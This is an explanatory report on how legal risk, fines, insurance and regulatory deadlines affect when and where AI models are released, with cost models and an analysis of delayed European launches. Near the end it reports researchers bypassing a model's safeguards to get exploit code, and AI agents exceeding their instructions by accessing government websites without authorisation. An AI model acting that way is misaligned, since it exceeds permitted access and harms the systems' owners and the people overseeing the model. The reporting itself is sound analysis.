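# How Expected Lawsuits and Legal Deadlines Shape the Release of AI Models

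## What a model release involves and where the law affects it

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer produces by training the model on text, images or other data. The developer releases the model when it lets outsiders use it. It has to decide when and where to launch, which features to include, and whether to share the weights or only let people use the model. Each decision can raise or lower the developer's legal exposure, meaning the fines, damages, court orders and legal costs it could face because of the release.

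### The four choices in a release

The law's simplest effect is on the release date. Google left the European Union out when it introduced its chatbot Bard in 2023, then launched it there later that year after talks with the Irish data protection authority and other regulators (Davies, *Why OpenAI’s Voice Mode, Meta’s Llama and Apple’s AI won’t be coming*, 2024).

Regional withholding means launching a model or feature in some places but not others, at least for a time. In October 2024 Meta announced a test of facial recognition for verifying users' identities. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) noted that Meta left out the EU, the United Kingdom and two American states, Texas and Illinois. Regional withholding therefore also happens within the United States, although people often discuss it as a European matter.

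A company can also release a product without one of its features. In June 2026 Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) announced that iPhone and iPad users in the EU would get the next operating system without Siri AI, the company's new assistant. They could still use it on a Mac. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law that requires the largest platforms to give rivals access on equal terms.

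Whether to publish a model's weights is the hardest release decision to reverse. With hosted access, people can use the model only on the company's servers, through an app or a programming interface (API) that other software sends requests to. With an open-weight release, the company publishes the trained parameters, or weights, and anyone can download and run them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes how OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek announced models of comparable ability early in 2025, but only DeepSeek published its weights. Some companies do both. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright in generative AI, describes how Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion for download and also ran it through its own website. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access: fully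 closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open.

The main legal difference between hosting a model and publishing its weights is how much control the developer keeps after launch. A developer that hosts its model can enforce its rules of use, monitor users and cut them off, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises. Published weights cannot be recalled, and Özcan and colleagues add that licence terms forbidding misuse are hard to enforce. If a court orders a company to withdraw a model, the company can switch off a hosted one, but with published weights it can only stop its own distribution, and existing copies would remain.

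Companies often combine these choices in a staged release, opening access in steps by user group, region or capability. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends, for safety, that developers start with a small group of users or an API, look for dangerous behaviour while the model is still easy to update or shut down, and then widen access or publish the weights. It is hard for outsiders to tell a stage in a safety plan from a delay requested by the legal department.

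### Lawsuits, investigations and deadlines

A private lawsuit begins when a person or company, such as an author, user or competitor, claims to have been wronged. They can sue under a particular statute only if it contains a private right of action, which lets affected people sue instead of waiting for a government body to act. Legislators can give enforcement to individuals, state attorneys general, federal agencies or some mixture, and Belfer Center's *Limiting a Private Right of Action in Federal Data Security* treats that choice as decisive for a privacy law's practical effect. Illinois and Texas, for example, both restrict the collection of face and fingerprint data, but the people affected can sue in Illinois, while only the attorney general can sue in Texas.

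American business groups dislike private rights of action. One opposing lobby, the Institute for Legal Reform, describes them in *What Is a Private Right of Action* as outsourcing enforcement to private lawyers and warns of abusive litigation. Scholz's *Private Rights of Action in Privacy Law* names the dispute over them as one of two holding up a federal privacy statute. The other is whether federal law should override state law. For a company planning a launch, a private right of action mainly means that more parties might sue. An attorney general has a limited budget and other work, whereas a state's residents can combine their claims in a class action, with lawyers who expect to be paid from the award.

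Claimants usually have to prove what they lost, which is difficult when the injury is, say, an unauthorised scan of their face. Statutory damages avoid this problem because the law sets an amount for each violation or person, owed without proof of actual loss. The US Copyright Act, for example, provides for $750 to $30,000 per infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Even small amounts add up to a large total when a product has processed millions of works or faces. A claimant may also ask for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. An order to withdraw a newly released model can harm a company more than paying damages.

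A company may get a few weeks or months of warning before a private suit, or none. Sometimes the warning is a cease-and-desist letter, in which a lawyer demands that the company stop some activity and threatens to sue if it doesn't. The letter is not a court order and doesn't bind the company by itself. But a company that carries on after receiving one will find it harder to argue later that it didn't know about the alleged problem, which matters where the law punishes wilful conduct more heavily.

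*Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) classified 559 opinions from US federal courts in which AI was central to the dispute, and found that the number had more than doubled since 2023. Excluding disputes over the use of AI in legal proceedings, corporations were the defendants in about 77% of cases, and individuals brought slightly more cases than companies did. Intellectual property was the most frequent subject. Judges mostly applied older law, so a developer cannot learn what it might owe just by reading an AI statute. The count has limits here because only about 13% of the opinions sorted by technology concerned generative AI, and because letters and early settlements produce no opinion to count.

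A regulator can open an investigation after a complaint or on its own initiative. The fines can be much larger than most private awards. They can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for serious breaches of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and 10% under the DMA, or 20% for repeat offences. Regulators can also order a company to stop what it is doing, though they often don't need to. In 2024 Meta paused training its language model on public Facebook and Instagram posts from Europe after requests from the Irish Data Protection Commission, which Meta complained had hindered the training, according to Taylor Wessing. Companies also tend to hear from a regulator well before any penalty, which gives the two sides time to negotiate. Apple says it held talks with EU officials about Siri AI over "the past several months" before the announcement.

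A statutory duty applies from a date set by the legislature, without anyone having to bring a case, and companies can know that date years in advance. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and regulators can enforce them from August 2026. The immediate cost is compliance, and companies that don't comply face fines later. 송 (2026), in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*, reported an estimated compliance cost of about €29,300 a year per system.

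Legislators sometimes move deadlines they set long in advance, so companies may plan launches around dates that later change. In the summer of 2026 the EU postponed the Act's requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, from August 2027 to August 2028. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) attributes the delay mainly to the late arrival of technical standards that companies needed to comply. Some companies also fail to comply once a deadline arrives. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data. On the day enforcement began, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, from the Irish research laboratory AIAL, found that many summaries were missing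 and others were very hard to find.

### Why a threat can be enough

A lawsuit may take years, by which time the company will have replaced the disputed product several times, so it has to decide whether to launch by guessing what a court would do. Even if it guesses correctly and wins, it must pay its lawyers, and in American civil cases it must usually give the other side relevant internal documents, in the stage known as discovery. Withdrawing a feature that customers already rely on also costs more than never having offered it. A company can therefore rationally hold back a product it believes is lawful, depending on the odds and the sums involved, which the next section covers.

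It is much less clear how often this happens than why it would. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) lists fear of liability among the reasons organisations abandon AI systems. Chappidi and Singh searched a public repository of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 cases in which an organisation had abandoned a system. Legal or regulatory concerns contributed to 38 of these (37 in the paper's table). They also surveyed practitioners, who described 17 projects that their organisations had abandoned or, in the respondents' opinion, should have abandoned. Legal concerns were a reason in only one, a language-model tool for software engineers, and that respondent had also selected every other category of reason.

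The gap probably comes from how the cases were selected. About 85% of the public cases involved systems already in use, and they entered the repository because somebody had objected to them. The survey could also reach projects dropped without publicity, where one would expect a mere legal threat to have its effect, but it found little evidence of this. Still, 17 cases from 28 respondents, recruited largely through professional networks, cannot show what happens inside the few companies that build the largest models. Fear of legal trouble is a documented reason for dropping AI systems, but how often it does so before launch is unknown.

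### Three grades of evidence

Outsiders rarely see how a company makes a release decision, so any claim that law delayed a release rests on one of three grades of evidence. A stated reason is one the company gave on record, a reported reason is one journalists got from unnamed sources, and an inferred reason is one observers deduced from the circumstances. Stated reasons are generally the strongest evidence and inferred reasons the weakest, but even a stated reason can be misleading.

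Apple explicitly gave the DMA as its reason for withholding Siri AI, naming the law in the headline of its explanation. The next day a European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called the decision "Apple's and Apple's only" and said that nothing in the DMA forbids new products, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2026). Both accounts can be literally true, because the DMA allows the assistant on the condition that competing assistants get equal access. The law was a cause in the sense that Apple chose to withhold the product rather than meet that condition on the Commission's terms.

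Other stated reasons are so vague that readers have to guess which law is meant. Meta announced in 2024 that it would keep a multimodal version of its Llama model, which handles images and sound as well as text, out of the EU because the regulatory environment there was "unpredictable". It named no law in that statement. Techzine's *Why Meta will keep its multimodal AI models out of Europe* attributed the decision to the AI Act. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* blamed privacy rules, but noted that Britain, which has similar data protection law, would get the model. The safest reading was in heise online's *Meta*, which found it unclear which law was responsible.

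Reported reasons have a different weakness, which is that nobody is accountable for them. In a list of products missing from Europe, Euronews (2025) cited Apple's own comments to explain the absence of iPhone Mirroring, which lets a user control a phone from a Mac. For the live translation feature of Apple's earphones, it wrote only that the DMA was "allegedly" to blame. In *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, the technology blog Pixel Envy welcomed the later dispute over Siri AI partly because both parties were arguing in public instead of leaking to the *Financial Times*.

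Inferring that the law delayed a release is the least reliable approach, as OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode shows. The spoken version of ChatGPT reached Britain in the autumn of 2024 but not the EU. Davies suggested the GDPR as a possible reason. CEPA, a think tank, pointed to doubts about whether the AI Act allows software that can recognise emotion in a voice. Taylor Wessing was sceptical, since the Act prohibits emotion recognition only in workplaces and educational institutions. OpenAI launched the feature across the EU within weeks, on 22 October, although neither law had changed. This suggests that the law did not bar the feature outright, though a short compliance review could explain the delay.

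Companies have a motive to blame the law even when it played a small part. Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations told Davies that withholding products was "a great tactic" for firms that want EU rules removed or simplified. In the same article, Bill Echikson of CEPA thought fear of breaking the rules was the main reason and pressure on policymakers a possible second. Nicolas (2026), in *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa*, reported similar suspicions about Apple. Meta signed an open letter complaining that Europe had become less competitive. GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* noted that the letter focused on open-source and multimodal models, the kind Meta was holding back. This doesn't prove the stated reasons false, because a company may both fear a law and want it repealed, and withholding a product can reduce its legal risk while putting pressure on lawmakers.

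Companies can also have the opposite motive, to hide legal reasons for a delay, and this leaves less evidence. If a company says it delayed a product because it feared the product broke a privacy law, a claimant's lawyer can quote that statement if the product launches later. Saying nothing, or citing product quality, is safer. The public record therefore probably overstates law as a cause where a company is lobbying and understates it where a company expects to be sued. This problem affects even careful research. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that 11% of the releases it studied reached the EU late or never, but it relies on public sources and attributes causes only "tentatively".

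### The question to test

When the law does change what a company does, the company may take more care, do less, or reveal less. Under a statute on face recognition, taking more care could mean asking users for consent and deleting the scans promptly. Doing less could mean switching the feature off in places where people can sue. Revealing less could mean leaving the feature as it was but publishing less about how it works, so that a violation is harder to prove. All three responses lower the company's legal exposure, but only the first improves the product, and the last makes the company harder to hold to account. The question for the cases that follow is which of these responses legal risk produces, and under what kinds of law.

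## How a company weighs a possible lawsuit before launch

To compare a launch with a lawsuit that may never come, a company has to express both in money. In the simplest version of the calculation, it should launch now if

*expected profit from the market > p × (damages or fines + value lost if a court orders withdrawal) + compliance cost*

where p is the chance of losing. The profit is what the launch would earn if nobody sued. The value lost on withdrawal includes the future sales that an injunction would end and the cost of rebuilding whatever depended on the product. The company pays the compliance cost whatever happens. Using a single p is a simplification, since a court may award damages and still leave the product on sale.

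The risk of having to withdraw a model can matter even when nobody claims damages. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sent senior technical staff to Washington over a weekend to argue against a US export control on models it had just launched.

### Damages per person and fines on turnover

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a feature earns $10 of profit per user, and a statute sets damages of $1,000 for each person whose rights the feature violates. Leave out withdrawal and compliance costs for now. With N users the company earns $10 × N and expects to pay p × $1,000 × N. N cancels out, so the launch loses money once p passes 1%, however many users there are. At $5,000 per person the limit falls to 0.2%. (The Illinois biometric statute uses these two amounts, the higher one for reckless or intentional violations.)

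If a fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover replaced the statute, a company that turns over $100 billion a year would pay at most $4 billion, however many users it had in that market.

| Users in the market | Profit | Launch pays if p is below: $1,000 per person | $5,000 per person | $4 billion fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $10 million | 1% | 0.2% | 0.25% |
| 10 million | $100 million | 1% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
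| 100 million | $1 billion | 1% | 0.2% | 25% |
| 500 million | $5 billion | 1% | 0.2% | any value |

Under statutory damages, the company gains nothing by growing. It can lower p, or it can exclude the people who are able to sue, which removes the exposure and costs only the profit from those people. Under the turnover fine, a large company has reason to skip a small country, where it would risk a share of its worldwide revenue for a modest profit, and to enter a large one even with poor odds. A small pilot keeps statutory damages low but doesn't reduce the maximum fine. This difference is smaller in practice because regulators can fine below the maximum and would probably fine a pilot less than a full launch.

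The 1% limit is also too high for a cautious company. All the users' claims depend on the same legal question, so the company will probably win or lose them together. With 10 million users and p at 1%, it faces a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. Under the formula, that is equivalent to a certain loss of $100 million, but few boards would consider the two equal.

### Why a company may wait even when launching would pay

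The formula compares launching now with never launching. A company can also wait, which is attractive when p will soon become clearer.

Suppose the same feature would earn $10 per user in each of two years, and a court will rule at the end of the first year on whether the statute covers it. There is a 1.5% chance that the court will decide it does, and a company that has already launched would then have to withdraw the feature and pay $1,000 per user. Launching now is worth $4.85 per user on average: $10 from the first year, plus $9.85 for a 98.5% chance of a second year, minus $15 in expected damages. A company that waits gives up the first year's earnings and launches only if the ruling is favourable, so it makes $9.85 on average, about twice as much. With these figures, waiting is better whenever the chance of a bad ruling is above 1%, although launching now stays profitable on average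 until that chance reaches about 2%.

The example assumes that the users will still be there a year later. If a rival is likely to win them in the meantime, waiting is worth less. The example also assumes that a ruling will come, but courts usually rule only after a company has launched and been sued, so each company would prefer a competitor to be the test case.

Companies seem to value clear rules. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, observe that large, well-advised corporations lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and will accept less favourable rules if they are clear. They explain that a company gets no reward for complying by a wide margin, but can pay more the worse its breach is. Greater uncertainty makes both wide compliance and breach more likely, but only a breach changes what the company pays.

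### Vague standards and too much or too little compliance

So far p has been a fixed number, but a company can usually change it by changing the product. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission's economics bureau, models a company that must choose how far to restrain a harmful activity before it knows how much restraint a court will require.

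Write x for the level of the activity, B(x) for the company's benefit from it, L(x) for the harm to others, and F(x) for the chance that a court finds x too high. If a company that loses must pay for all the harm, its expected gain is B(x) − F(x)L(x). The best level for society is the one at which a little more activity adds as much harm as benefit. At that level, the company's gain from a little more activity is

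[1 − F(x)]L′(x) − F′(x)L(x)

where the dashes mark rates of change. The first term reflects the chance of escaping liability altogether, and it pushes the company towards doing too little to comply. The second reflects the fact that each bit of restraint lowers the chance of paying the whole bill, which pushes the company towards doing too much. Either can be larger. Calfee and Craswell assume a company that cares only about average profit, so over-compliance in their model doesn't depend on timidity. It can occur even when courts' errors are as likely to favour the company as to hurt it.

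Calfee and Craswell also consider a fixed fine, the closest of their cases to statutory damages. In an invented example, a company faces a fine of $100 million, and a consent screen would prevent $2 million of harm. If the screen cuts the chance of the fine from 30% to 20%, it saves the company $10 million on average, so the company would pay up to five times what the screen is worth to the public. If the screen cuts the chance only from 30% to 29%, it saves $1 million, and the company may refuse to build a screen that would be worth having. Under their rule, the right fine is the extra harm divided by the change in probability, which is $20 million in the first case and $200 million in the second.

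Older economic advice was to set the penalty by dividing the total harm by the chance of punishment. Calfee and Craswell find that, for a fixed fine, this works only when the choice is all or nothing. Some releases come close to that, such as the choice between launching in a country and staying out. But when a company can adjust its consent screens, filters and storage periods, how much it improves them will depend on how much it expects each change to influence a judge.

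### Taking care and limiting the scale

A company can reduce harm by making each use safer or by allowing fewer uses. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that the two main kinds of liability affect these choices differently. Under a negligence rule, someone who causes harm pays only if they failed to take reasonable care. Shavell gives the example of motorists, who will drive carefully to avoid liability but then drive as much as they like, because they don't pay for the accidents that still happen. Under strict liability, they pay for every accident they cause, however careful they were, so they also consider whether each trip is worth making.

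If a statute requires only reasonable precautions from an AI developer, the developer can be expected to take them and then launch everywhere. If the developer must pay for each violation regardless of its precautions, it also has a reason to limit the number of users. Limiting users is the right result when a product stays harmful after every sensible precaution. Shavell's conclusion depends, however, on the company paying exactly the loss it causes. Statutory damages may be far higher than that loss, in which case a company would withhold products whose benefits exceed their harms.

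In Shavell's model, sellers under strict liability raise their prices to cover expected claims, as taxi firms would raise fares. A company that gives a feature away has no price to raise, so it is more likely to exclude some people from using the feature.

### Companies that could not pay

The formula assumes a company that loses a lawsuit can pay the damages. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) concludes that parties who can't pay in full engage in too many risky activities and take too little care. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because they can lose no more than they have. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then spend too little on making it safe.

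In the earlier example, 10 million users bring $100 million in profit and could bring $10 billion in damages. For a company that can pay those damages in full, launching stops being worthwhile when p reaches 1%. A start-up with $50 million can lose only that money and the new profit. If it stays out, it keeps its $50 million. If it launches, it ends up with $150 million if it wins the lawsuit and nothing if it loses, so launching is worthwhile until p reaches two thirds. The same statute may therefore keep the richest company out of a market and hardly affect the poorest. Founders and investors who expect their start-up to be worth billions one day have more to lose than its current assets, which should make them more careful than this arithmetic implies.

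Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence, because taking proper care then removes the liability entirely. Insurance is another remedy, but companies with few assets have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover, seven tenths of the premium would pay for losses they would never have borne. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) therefore examined requiring participants to have insurance or a minimum level of assets. Either requirement can improve decisions, but may also shut out small companies that ought to be allowed in. Compulsory insurance makes companies more careful if insurers can see how careful they are, and less careful if insurers can't.

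### Insurers' exclusions and warnings to investors

During 2025 and 2026 insurers moved to limit their cover for AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, wrote three optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", and the other two each remove part of that (Insurance Journal, 2026). The definition quoted by Big “I”, in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, includes any trained system that can create content or responses. The insurer Berkley wrote a broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals, which applies to almost any use or development of AI. Insurance Journal could not establish how many insurers had adopted Verisk's wording, and a lawyer it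 interviewed expected some to charge more for AI risks instead of excluding them.

The largest developers may struggle to get enough insurance. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering using investors' money to pay claims, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reported that the coverage figures were disputed. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by Asianet Newsable, said insurers could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that became "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". A single fault in a model used by millions of people can produce many claims at once. EconoFact adds that insurers lack reliable data for estimating such losses.

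Anthropic has since given investors a similar account in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports the company's warning that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. The company also disclosed that it had promised to compensate some parties without any upper limit, and that insurance had not paid all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic also told investors that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*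 (EconoTimes, 2026). The filing therefore covers both sides of the formula, the possible damages and the burden of avoiding them.

Risk warnings in such filings are limited evidence about launches. Companies list risks partly because shareholders can sue over an omission, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document, calls the genre mostly repetitious boilerplate. A warning shows that the company's lawyers thought of a risk, but the company may not have changed a launch because of it.

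Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion. A company with that much money could pay a copyright or privacy claim of the usual size, so it has good reason to take p seriously. Like Shavell's electricity company, though, it could not cover the harm from a catastrophe costing trillions. Insurers that exclude AI altogether make this problem worse in one respect, because they have no reason to inspect a developer's precautions.

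### Two ways to lower p

A company loses a case only if it broke the law and somebody can prove it. So p is roughly the chance that the product breaks the law multiplied by the chance that a claimant or regulator sues and proves it. Calfee and Craswell note that the chance of liability also depends on the level of enforcement, the cost of suing, the rules of evidence and the burden of proof. In a 2017 CLS Blue Sky Blog post summarizing their paper, Baker and Raskolnikov list ease of proof among the reasons regulators with limited resources pursue some violations before others.

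The feature in the earlier example earns $10 per user, and damages are $1,000 per person. If there is a 4% chance that it breaks the law and a 50% chance that someone could prove it, p is 2%, expected damages are $20 per user, and the launch loses money. A consent screen costing $1 per user might cut the chance of a violation to 1%. Alternatively, the company might cut the chance of proof to 12.5% by publishing less about how the feature works and keeping fewer records. Either option lowers p to 0.5% and expected damages to $5 per user, so the company makes $4 per user if it asks for consent and $5 if it conceals.

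A small change in the assumptions reverses the ranking. If a court would treat the concealment as intentional and award $5,000 per person, expected damages rise to $25 and the company loses $15 per user. Because the formula uses only the two chances multiplied together, p alone isn't enough to predict whether a company will improve its product or hide the violation. The choice depends on what a real improvement costs, how likely the concealment is to come out, and how heavily a court would punish it.

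## How often models reach Europe late, and why

Outsiders can see when and where a company launches a model, even though they can't see how it weighs a possible lawsuit. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) used launch dates to measure how often Europeans had to wait for large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They listed 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compared when each became available in the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom.

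### What the researchers found

The EU got 11% of the releases later than the US or not at all, and the UK figure was 7%. Meta had the highest rates of the four companies, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

The researchers count 68 cases of delay or non-release. They seem to count the EU and the UK separately, because 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26, which add up to about 67. A model that came late to both places would then be counted twice, so the number of different models could be closer to 41.

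Europeans seldom had to wait for the best model available. GovAI checked which model ranked highest at each moment on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. People in the UK never had to wait for the top model, but those in the EU waited 71 days in the spring of 2024 for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Developers in the EU could use it through the API as soon as Americans could.

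Delays also became less common over the eight years, and the researchers found no publicly released model that came late to the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026. A period this short could have no delays by chance. At the average pace for the whole period, the four companies would have released about 20 models in those five months, and if each had an 11% chance of coming late, there would be about a 10% chance that none did. But luck is not a very good explanation, because companies probably release models faster now than in 2018, and delays were already declining before 2026.

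GovAI suggests two other explanations. The companies may have turned from research organisations into commercial ones, with experienced compliance staff and more to gain from selling everywhere. Or regulators may have made it clearer how data protection law applies to language models. The first explanation fits OpenAI and Anthropic better than Google and Meta, which had large legal departments and European businesses long before 2018. Meta nevertheless has the worst record of the four, so experience with compliance can't be the only factor.

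The researchers attribute 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. The remaining three fall into neither group. Data protection law seems to have been the main legal obstacle, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced more difficulty than text-only models.

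Britain kept most of the GDPR when it left the EU, so the wording of the law can't explain why the EU had more late releases. GovAI points to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models. Language might also matter, because a company can launch an English-only model more easily in Britain than in the EU. But there were only nine non-regulatory cases, too few to account for the fifteen or so extra late releases in the EU. The comparison supports Calfee and Craswell's point that a company's chance of being held liable depends on enforcement as well as on the rule.

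### How far to trust the causes

The researchers inferred these causes tentatively from public sources, but some of that caution was lost when the findings reached the press. Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* quotes John Lidiard, a co-author of the report, as saying that European regulation, "primarily the GDPR", had led companies to delay or withhold models. The article opens by blaming data protection rules for the entire 11%, whereas the researchers attribute only 56 of the 68 cases to regulation of any kind. Markeviciute also writes that the rules are "stalling AI adoption", but the researchers measured when models became available, not how many people used them.

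Public sources probably overstate the role of regulation. When a model launches in America but not in Europe, most observers think of regulation first, and a company that is really short of chips has little reason to correct them. Still, 22 of the researchers' 56 attributions would have to be wrong for regulation to explain only half of the cases. That many mistakes would be surprising if the cases were all independent, but they are not. A single policy, such as Meta's on multimodal Llama models in the EU, can cover several releases, and anyone who misread Meta's motives would get all of them wrong.

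I would be wrong to treat the 11% as a measure of what Europeans lost. 

In this percentage, a week's delay counts the same as permanent absence, and a minor update counts the same as a flagship model. Each company averages nearly 12 releases a year, so the list must contain many minor ones. The result also depends on what counts as a release. For example, Claude 3 Opus was 71 days late on the website but on time through the API.

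### What the count leaves out

Apple, Microsoft and the Chinese developers are not among the four companies, and a count of models also misses most product features, including Apple's Siri AI. In January 2025 Fortune (2025) listed late European arrivals that included Microsoft's Copilot, Apple's AI features and OpenAI's video generator Sora, which was then unavailable in both the EU and the UK. A broader count might well find a higher rate of delay, caused by different laws, since competition law affects a phone's operating system more than it affects a chatbot.

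Using the United States as the baseline hides two further effects. A company that withholds a feature from Illinois and Texas, as Meta did with its facial recognition test, still counts as having launched it in the US. And if fear of a copyright suit delays a model everywhere, the model comes out in Europe and the US on the same day and counts as on time.

The count also misses companies that respond to the law by improving their products. If a developer removes personal data from its training set, adds a consent screen and launches everywhere on the same day, the law has changed the release without delaying it. Launch dates mainly show whether companies held back releases, and provide almost no evidence of whether they took more care or disclosed less.

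### Why the AI Act hardly appears

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or prevented any release. The Act had little opportunity to do so, because its duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten of the 96 months in the data. Regulators could not enforce those duties until August 2026, after the data end, so a company that ignored them before then ran little immediate risk of a fine.

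Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, reports that the researchers warn enforcement could create new barriers. Markeviciute makes a similar point about the DMA, which the EU began to enforce only in 2023. Markeviciute adds that the EU's current review of its copyright rules could also make the most advanced models harder to get.

Comparing releases before and after August 2026 would be a better test of the AI Act's effect, but it would not isolate that effect, because by then companies and the US government were restricting powerful models for reasons unrelated to European law.

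### Security and export controls in 2026

Some developers now give a powerful model only to organisations they choose, an arrangement known as trusted access. GovAI names three examples from early 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos. It treats them separately from the European delays, which makes sense because most Americans couldn't use them either.

Trusted access can still leave Europe behind if most of the chosen organisations are American. Anthropic offered Mythos through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let defenders find and fix software flaws before attackers have similar tools. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, noted that Amazon, Apple and Nvidia got early access, and argued that the head start helps only if it extends beyond companies of that size.

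In June 2026 a US government order led to two models being withdrawn from Europe. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days after the public release, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

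Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could do the same, and that new releases would stop across the industry if recalling a product over one narrow bypass became the general standard. It nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

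The government let some American organisations have Mythos 5 back on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026) called this outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic promised US officials earlier access to future models with major national security capabilities, and quick notice of serious bypasses.

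Anthropic therefore did less at first, then took more care and disclosed more, at least to the government. According to Anthropic, the new filter added little safety because the same abilities were available elsewhere, but this is disputable, since Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger. The episode also showed a practical limit on withholding models by region. A company can close a service in one country, but it can't sort its users by citizenship within hours, so an order aimed at foreigners also took the model away from Americans.

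OpenAI's delays that autumn were its own decisions. It slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after finding that the model's hacking abilities could reach the "critical" level in its safety framework. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got access first, on 3 September, and that paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers.

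On 28 September OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation.

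Beaumont described the release as delayed, while the headline of Hale (2026), *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, described it as pulled. "Pulled" may be more accurate. OpenAI's next release was GPT-6.2, on 17 November, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) names GPT-6 Astra as its predecessor, which suggests that OpenAI skipped GPT-6.1.

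OpenAI gave a specific reason, and the company had already accepted a pause in training. One could also suspect a legal motive here, but only by inference, because unauthorised access to a government computer can be a crime in the United States and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement.

GovAI concludes that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. The June order supports this, but Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, while EU users had waited ten weeks for the web version of Claude 3 Opus.

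### Pressure on lawmakers or real uncertainty

Companies might withhold products from Europe to press for weaker rules. Verdi considered this a great tactic, but told Davies that some companies were losing money by staying out and might not keep doing so for long, because Europe "remains a very lucrative market".

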